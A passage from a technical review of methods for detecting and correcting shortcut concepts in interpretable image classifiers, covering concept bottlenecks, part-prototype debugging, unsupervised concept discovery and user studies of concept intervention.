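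Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect that a vocabulary is incomplete. They compare the named concepts with unnamed features extracted from a network's activations. Their similarity measure gives most weight to directions that affect the class prediction, and each similarity lies between −1 and 1. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between named concepts $r$ and $l$, and let $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ be their similarities to an unnamed feature $j$. The three are in conflict, or "frustrated", if

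$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj}).$$

Their illustration is a traveller who knows only the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. Going underground shortens both, which makes no sense to someone without a concept of depth. In 50 simulations of this setting, the frustration score was higher on a round Earth, where depth affects both distances, than on a flat one, where it affects neither ($p = 0.005$). An ordinary similarity measure didn't detect the difference ($p = 0.118$).

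The test only finds missing concepts that produce conflicting signs. In the horse photographs, "horse" and "rider" would probably be positively related to each other and to the tag, so all three signs would agree and the test would miss the tag. If the test does find an unnamed feature, someone still has to work out what it represents before anyone can forbid it. Parisini and colleagues tested adding a missing concept to the vocabulary, but not penalising one.

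### Better labels and visible prototypes

The most direct fix is to correct the concept module. In the bird audit, replacing species-level labels with labels for each photograph raised the share of body concepts located near the right part from 18% to 46%, but the share for head concepts fell from 80% to 59%. The shares for tail and leg concepts remained low, at 8% and 4%. Pixel masks could also help here, because a bird's head and wing occupy different pixels. They would not help with a "cube" score that depends on colour, because an object's shape and colour occupy the same pixels, which is also why masks fail on the whole classifier.

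Before correcting a concept, a user has to see what it means in the model. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that bases every concept prediction on small pictures called prototypes. A segmentation program cuts the image into parts, and the model matches each part with the most similar prototype. Each prototype has a list of concepts, such as "small, cyan, sphere, metal", which the part inherits. The meaning of "red" is the set of prototypes with "red" on their lists. A user could therefore see if, for example, all the prototypes for large cubes were grey.

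Prototypes could also hide information, so the model converts each one to a picture and back before using it. Information missing from the picture can't influence the prediction. Users can correct the list for a prototype, delete the prototype or add a new one.

To test these corrections, Colamonaco and colleagues trained models on wrong concept labels. On pairs of coloured digits, deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their lists raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. They did not test a penalty on attributes. When trained on correct labels, their models matched an ordinary bottleneck model's concept accuracy on the digits (99.2%) and on CUB (about 90%), but scored lower on celebrity portraits (78.5% compared with 81.3%).

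Colamonaco and colleagues argue that their model avoids leakage because it rounds its concepts. Saralajew and colleagues disagree for species-level labels, because rounded concepts can still identify the bird. For CUB, the prototype model also treats the whole photograph as one part, so it can use the head to predict the wing.

### Concepts found without labels

Both repairs start with concepts that a person has named. *Neural Concept Binder* instead looks for concepts in unlabelled images and leaves naming them until later. The model learns by reconstructing the image. It divides each slot into blocks, and each block should come to hold one kind of attribute. A clustering program then groups similar contents within each block. Each cluster becomes a concept with a code such as K5, and a new object gets the code of the stored example closest to it.

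The user finds out what K5 means by looking at examples, or by putting K5 into another object and letting the model draw the result. They can then merge two clusters that mean the same thing, delete a bad cluster or add a new one. The codes keep most of the information about the attributes. With 2,000 labelled examples, a classifier predicted CLEVR attributes from the codes with 97.3% accuracy, compared with 98.9% from the original continuous values. With 20 examples, accuracy was higher with the codes, at 88.6% compared with 79.1%.

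Revising the clusters improved results on Sudoku puzzles that used CLEVR objects in place of digits, but the "human" revisions were simulated. Revisions by GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, improved results when there were few example images for each digit and worsened them when there were many. Because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently, it merged or removed too many concepts.

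The blocks don't fully separate attributes. For class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3, a neural classifier's explanation consisted of five codes. A person who inspected them read one as "large", three as "grey" and one as "red or grey", and summed up the rule as "a large gray object". The explanation did not include "cube". A user who forbade only one of the four codes that include grey would leave three others for the classifier to use.

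*Neural Concept Binder* also tested the correction on the confounded version of CLEVR-Hans3. A penalty on the classifier's explanations considerably reduced the effect of grey, and setting the grey concepts to zero worked better. This result favours removing a column over penalising it, at least where no class needs the attribute. It also shows that a penalty can work on concepts the model found without labels, provided someone has identified all the relevant ones. The paper suggests retraining the blocks with user feedback but does not test this.

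Finding concepts without labels doesn't by itself remove the shortcut. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the same kind of concepts without user feedback. In their own method, one network selects twelve concepts to help the classifier, another selects twelve to mislead it, and the classifier receives only the selected concepts. The table gives percentage accuracies on CLEVR-Hans3.

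| Training images without the confounder | Classifier | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary neural classifier | 98.7 | 95.0 | 3.7 |
| None | with helping and misleading networks | 99.4 | 94.2 | 5.2 |
| 1% | ordinary neural classifier | 99.1 | 94.8 | 4.3 |
| 1% | with helping and misleading networks | 99.4 | 97.1 | 2.3 |
| 5% | ordinary neural classifier | 98.4 | 96.1 | 2.3 |
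| 5% | with helping and misleading networks | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 |

Without clean images, the ordinary classifier did slightly better on CLEVR-Hans3 than Turan and colleagues' method, although they write that their method had the best test accuracy in every setting. Both started from a smaller gap than the uncorrected 2021 model, which lost 16.8 points. The 1% is 105 images, and someone who already knows the confounder and can collect that many images without it may not need to correct any explanations.

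Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, tried to separate the attributes more cleanly. They assume that each object's slot is roughly a sum of separate contributions,

$$s_i \approx \sum_{j} f_j(c_{ji}) + b,$$

where $c_{ji}$ is the content of block $j$ for object $i$, $f_j$ is a learned function and $b$ is a constant. Changing an object from red to blue should then shift its slot in the same direction whatever its shape.

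They checked this by measuring the same change on two different objects. On simple CLEVR scenes with ordinary slot attention, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.66, compared with 0.22 for changes to different attributes. On the more realistic MOVi-C images, where a different slot method often divided the objects wrongly, the values were 0.22 and 0.10. Colour evidently has a common direction, but only an approximate one. At a similarity of 0.66, removing the part of one object's shift that lies along the other's leaves $\sqrt{1-0.66^2} \approx 75\%$ of its length. Some of that remainder may be noise, but a penalty along a single estimated direction could miss part of the colour.

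In tests of its design choices, the full method scored 0.97 for disentanglement, which is high when each block holds only one attribute. It scored 0.73 for completeness, which is high when each attribute sits in only one block. Banning one block would therefore be unlikely to affect other attributes, but could leave some information about the forbidden attribute in other blocks. Gandhi and colleagues changed attributes by swapping blocks between objects, but they did not test a classifier, user corrections or a penalty. Their model also has no blocks for the background, the lighting or the style of the whole image, so there would again be no cell to mark for a confounder in any of these.

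## Concept feedback outside synthetic scenes and with real users

Many confounders in photographs lie in the background. For example, one species of bird may appear mostly at sea and another mostly on branches. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let users correct such faults without a table. Part-prototype networks learn small image parts typical of each class and classify a photograph by how well it matches them. The user can forbid a part that shows the wrong thing and protect one that shows the right thing.

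### Forbidding an image part

The network first turns a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. A prototype $p$ is a learned vector of the same length, and its match with region $q$ is

$$\mathrm{act}(p,q) = \log\frac{\|p-q\|^2+1}{\|p-q\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small number. Only the prototype's best match in the photograph counts, and a linear layer turns these matches into class scores. A background patch can therefore affect the prediction only if some prototype responds to it. One round of correction goes as follows:

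1. For each prototype, the program shows the training photographs that match it best and highlights the matching area.
2. The user rejects any highlighted area that shows a confounder, either for one class or for all of them, and can mark a particularly good area as worth keeping.
3. The program cuts out the marked areas and stores their features as forbidden parts $f$ or protected parts $u$.
4. Training continues with two extra terms in the loss.

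With $m$ classes, and with $P_y$, $F_y$ and $U_y$ for the prototypes, forbidden parts and protected parts of class $y$, the extra terms are

$$\frac{\lambda_f}{m}\sum_{y}\max_{p\in P_y,\,f\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f)\;-\;\frac{\lambda_r}{m}\sum_{y}\min_{p\in P_y,\,u\in U_y}\mathrm{act}(p,u).$$

In each class, the first term pushes away the prototype that best matches a forbidden part. The second strengthens the weakest match between a prototype and a protected part. The rounds end when the user finds no more confounders.

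The first term acts mainly at close range. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the value Bontempelli and colleagues used, it is 18.4 for an exact match, 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. A prototype that moves from a forbidden patch of sky to a patch of sea with quite different features therefore incurs little of the penalty.

Unlike a pixel mask, which applies to one photograph, a forbidden part applies to all of them. It can also cover a confounder that has no name or column. But because it is a piece of an image, it can't single out a confounder such as a cube's colour, which can't be separated from the cube.

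In a first test, Bontempelli and colleagues took five species from the CUB bird photographs and pasted a square into the training images of three of them, with the colour depending on the species. The test images had no squares. Forbidding one example of each square was enough for the network to match one trained on clean photographs. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes that respond to pixels the user has masked as irrelevant. With three masks it did no better than the uncorrected network, and even with a mask for every training image it did worse than the network trained on clean photographs.

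That comparison may be unfair to pixel masks. Bontempelli and colleagues kept the penalty weight from the original IAIA-BL study because other values gave inconsistent results. On digits with corner patches, the 2017 gradient penalty recovered all the lost accuracy. The test still shows that three pieces of feedback can be enough when each applies to a whole set of images.

### Laypeople and bird backgrounds

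The revised version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) includes an experiment with people recruited online. It used the five bird species whose natural backgrounds had misled the network most. In each round, ten new participants looked at the highlighted patches and decided whether each patch covered part of the bird or almost only background. If at least eight of the ten chose background, the program treated the patch as a confounder.

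Participants needed about six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96% of the time. After two rounds of corrections, they found nothing more to reject. The average F1 score, which combines how many of a species' birds the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90.

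The gains were uneven, with two species improving by 0.26 and another by only 0.01. CUB has about 20 test photographs per species, so small differences may reflect only one or two photographs. The first version of the study reported the same scores before correction but an average of only 0.62 afterwards, so the size of the gain also varies with the details of the session or the training.

The corrections also uncovered new confounders. Once the network could no longer rely on the branches and the sky, a prototype for one species came to represent the sea. The users caught this only because they inspected the prototypes again in the next round.

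These real users gave usable feedback, but they only had to judge whether a patch showed a bird, which anyone can do. Deciding whether a bird's striped chest should count as evidence for its species takes knowledge that most people don't have.

Bontempelli and colleagues trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, and tested it on images from other collections. Such networks often rely on annotations or on traces of how the image was taken. After several rounds of correction, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The feedback came from their own laboratory, which they justified by the high agreement in the bird experiment. But agreement about birds is weak evidence that people without medical training can judge an X-ray.

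The final score is also low. The test set has 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If F1 refers to the positive class, a program that called every image positive would score

$$\frac{2\times 597}{2\times 597 + 1{,}147} \approx 0.51 .$$

If the score is an average over both classes, always giving the same answer would score at most about 0.40. The corrections improved the network a lot in relative terms, but it was still far from a reliable classifier.

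### Named concepts for the objects in a photograph

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) builds a system for photographs that is closer to the 2021 design because it also names the attributes of each object. An object detector finds the objects and cuts them out. SpLiCE, a program that relies on CLIP (a network trained on images and text), describes the whole photograph and each cut-out with a few words from a large vocabulary. The system then combines the word scores, and a linear layer predicts the class. The other parts are pretrained, so only this layer needs training and nobody has to label attributes.

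The main test was COCOLogic, a set of everyday photographs sorted into ten classes by rules such as "a couch or a chair, and no person". Accuracy was 58.8% when the model used only words for the whole photograph, and 68.8% when it also used words for individual objects. Giving the whole-photograph model as many active words as the object version raised its accuracy only to 60.0%, so most of the gain came from looking at the objects. The gain also depended on the object detector, which was trained on the same collection of photographs. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a general-purpose segmentation program replaced the detector.

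*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* tested no user feedback. A correction would be simple to make, since the score for class $y$ is

$$s_y = \sum_l w_{yl}\,c_l + b_y,$$

where $c_l$ is the combined score for word $l$ and $w_{yl}$ its weight. The derivative of the class score with respect to the word is just $w_{yl}$. A user who wants one class to ignore a word can set that weight to zero, without a gradient penalty and without changing the other classes.

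But this would forbid the word for the whole photograph. The best version adds up the scores of all the objects, so if "grey" and "car" both score highly, the classifier can't distinguish a grey car from a car on a grey road. Keeping a separate list of words for each object preserves the connection but lowers accuracy from 68.8% to 66.3%, using up to three objects in both cases. Separate lists also bring back the problem of row order, because the detector sorts objects by confidence score.

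The concept words are less reliable than CLEVR's attributes. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* reports that small cut-outs sometimes get noisy descriptions, and cites evidence that concepts from such pretrained models can agree poorly with experts' annotations even when the classifier does well. Because of concept leakage, other words could also encode the forbidden information.

According to *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, earlier object-based bottleneck models had been limited to synthetic data. Its examples include the 2021 model and 2024 work by Delfosse and colleagues on reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards for their actions.

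### Corrections in conversation

All these systems learn from a large training set before they receive corrections. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, instead studied a learner that starts with almost no concepts and learns new ones from a teacher. The learner must tell types of toy truck apart in simulated scenes. It knows that trucks have loads and cabins but not which types of truck exist. When the teacher uses an unfamiliar word, the learner adds it as a new concept.

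If the learner calls a missile truck a dump truck, the teacher gives the right name and asks for the reason. The learner may point to a part and answer that it took this for a dumper. The teacher can then object in two ways:

- "This is not a dumper" corrects the recognition of the part. The learner stores the part as a negative example.
- "Container trucks have dumpers, too" corrects the reasoning. The teacher then explains which parts do distinguish the two types, and the learner stores these statements as rules.

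This separates faults in the concept module from faults in the reasoning module. In the 2021 study, the user had to judge which module was at fault. Neither correction needs gradient training. The learner recognises a part by comparing it with stored examples, so a new example takes effect at once.

A rule changes how the learner weighs what it sees. In a simplified example with one type of truck and one part, vision alone gives a probability of 0.4 that the object is a dump truck and 0.9 that it has a dumper. The rule "dump trucks have dumpers" reduces the weight of any interpretation with only one of the two to a hundredth, in line with the 0.99 setting Park and colleagues used.

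| Interpretation | Weight with dumper at 0.9 | Weight with dumper at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dump truck with a dumper | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3600 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0800 |
| Dump truck without a dumper | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0004 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0032 |
| Another truck with a dumper | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0054 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0012 |
| Another truck without a dumper | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0600 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4800 |
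| Resulting probability of a dump truck | 85% | 15% |

If the learner has mistaken another part for a dumper, the rule produces a confident wrong answer. If negative examples then lower the part's score to 0.2, the same rule supports the opposite conclusion.

Park and colleagues counted mistakes over 120 trucks, averaged over 30 runs. When four truck types differed only in their load, a learner that was poor at recognising parts made fewer mistakes with rules than with labels alone, and fewer still with corrections to its explanations. When five types differed in load and cabin, the same learner made more mistakes with rules alone than with labels, but adding corrections restored a small advantage over labels. The corrections helped significantly when part recognition started out poor ($p = 0.015$) or moderate ($p = 0.005$), but not when it started out good ($p = 0.187$).

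The experiments measure how fast a learner picks up new concepts, not how well a confounder is removed. The trucks' colours varied at random, so colour was a distraction rather than a shortcut. Park and colleagues also assumed that the teacher's rules were always correct, and they report no human participants.

Their dialogue would miss a perfect confounder anyway, because the teacher asks for a reason only after a wrong answer. If every dump truck in training were red, a learner that relied on colour would name them all correctly, and the teacher would never ask for its reason. Teso and Kersting's procedure avoids this by showing explanations for correct predictions too.

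### Whether people notice a wrong attribute

Two large experiments from 2026 show how far ordinary people are from the perfect simulated user of the 2021 study. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked participants either to classify ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or to classify ten photographs as one of two species of sparrow. After exclusions, 363 participants remained in the email task and 342 in the bird task.

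One group of participants worked without the model. A second saw the model's predicted class, and a third also saw the six concepts behind it, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. A fourth group could also switch each concept on or off and see the prediction change. The model was right on eight of the ten items. The table gives percentages, and its last five rows cover only the fourth group.

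| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 76 | 73 |
| Accuracy with the predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Accuracy with class and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Accuracy with concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |
| Wrong concept values that participants changed | 22 | 33 |
| Correct concept values that participants changed | 9 | 5 |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36 | 35 |
| Accuracy on items where they changed a concept | 82 | 88 |
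| Accuracy on items where they changed none | 83 | 79 |

People made far more changes to wrong values than to correct ones, but they left most of the errors in place. This was partly because about a third of them never used the controls. Those who used them changed about 34% of the wrong values for emails and 51% for birds.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how many changes were improvements. Each participant saw 60 concept values, six for each of ten items, and made 6.87 changes on average in the email task. If nobody changed the same value twice, and $w$ is the share of values that were wrong, then

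$$0.22\,w + 0.09\,(1-w) = \frac{6.87}{60}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \approx 0.19 .$$

The share of changes that corrected an error was then $0.22 \times 0.19 / 0.1145$, or a little over a third. The same calculation for birds, with 9.62 changes per person, gives about four fifths. Repeated changes to the same value would lower both estimates. Some of the email "errors" may be matters of opinion, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a message has an "operational tone".

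The bird data were also cleaner than most real data, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand instead of relying on CUB's species-level labels. People were more accurate on items where they changed a concept, but this may be because more attentive participants both change more concepts and classify better. Bogani and colleagues doubt that attentiveness explains the whole difference, since excluding people who never changed a concept raised accuracy in the bird task but not in the email task.

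Displaying the concepts had a separate benefit in the email task. When the model's prediction was wrong, participants answered correctly 68% of the time if they saw the concepts, compared with 55% if they saw only the predicted class. The concepts evidently gave some people a reason to distrust a bad prediction, even when they couldn't change anything.

Earlier experiments were much smaller. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which changing concepts helped people playing Blackjack, particularly when the model was often wrong. However, each group had only 13 participants.

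None of this quite tests the correction that Stammer and colleagues had in mind. The participants judged whether a concept was present, whereas a user who says "grey never matters" judges whether it is relevant, which requires some knowledge of the true rule. A person may see that a cube is grey without knowing whether the class depends on it. The participants were also trying to classify the item, so they had little reason to correct a concept when they already felt sure of the answer. Someone auditing the model might find more errors.

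Collecting several opinions helps only if the number of votes required suits the task. Suppose ten people each change a wrong value with a probability of 33% and a correct one with a probability of 5%, as in the bird task, and every error is equally easy to spot. The prototype experiment's rule of eight votes out of ten would catch 0.3% of the errors. Requiring two votes would catch 89% of them but also flag 9% of the correct values. Eight votes was a sensible threshold for patches of background, where people agreed 96% of the time.

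Mistakes also do more harm when feedback changes the training. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, a wrong change affected one prediction for one person. A mistaken global rule, such as "a striped chest never matters", would apply to every training image and stay in the model until someone noticed it.
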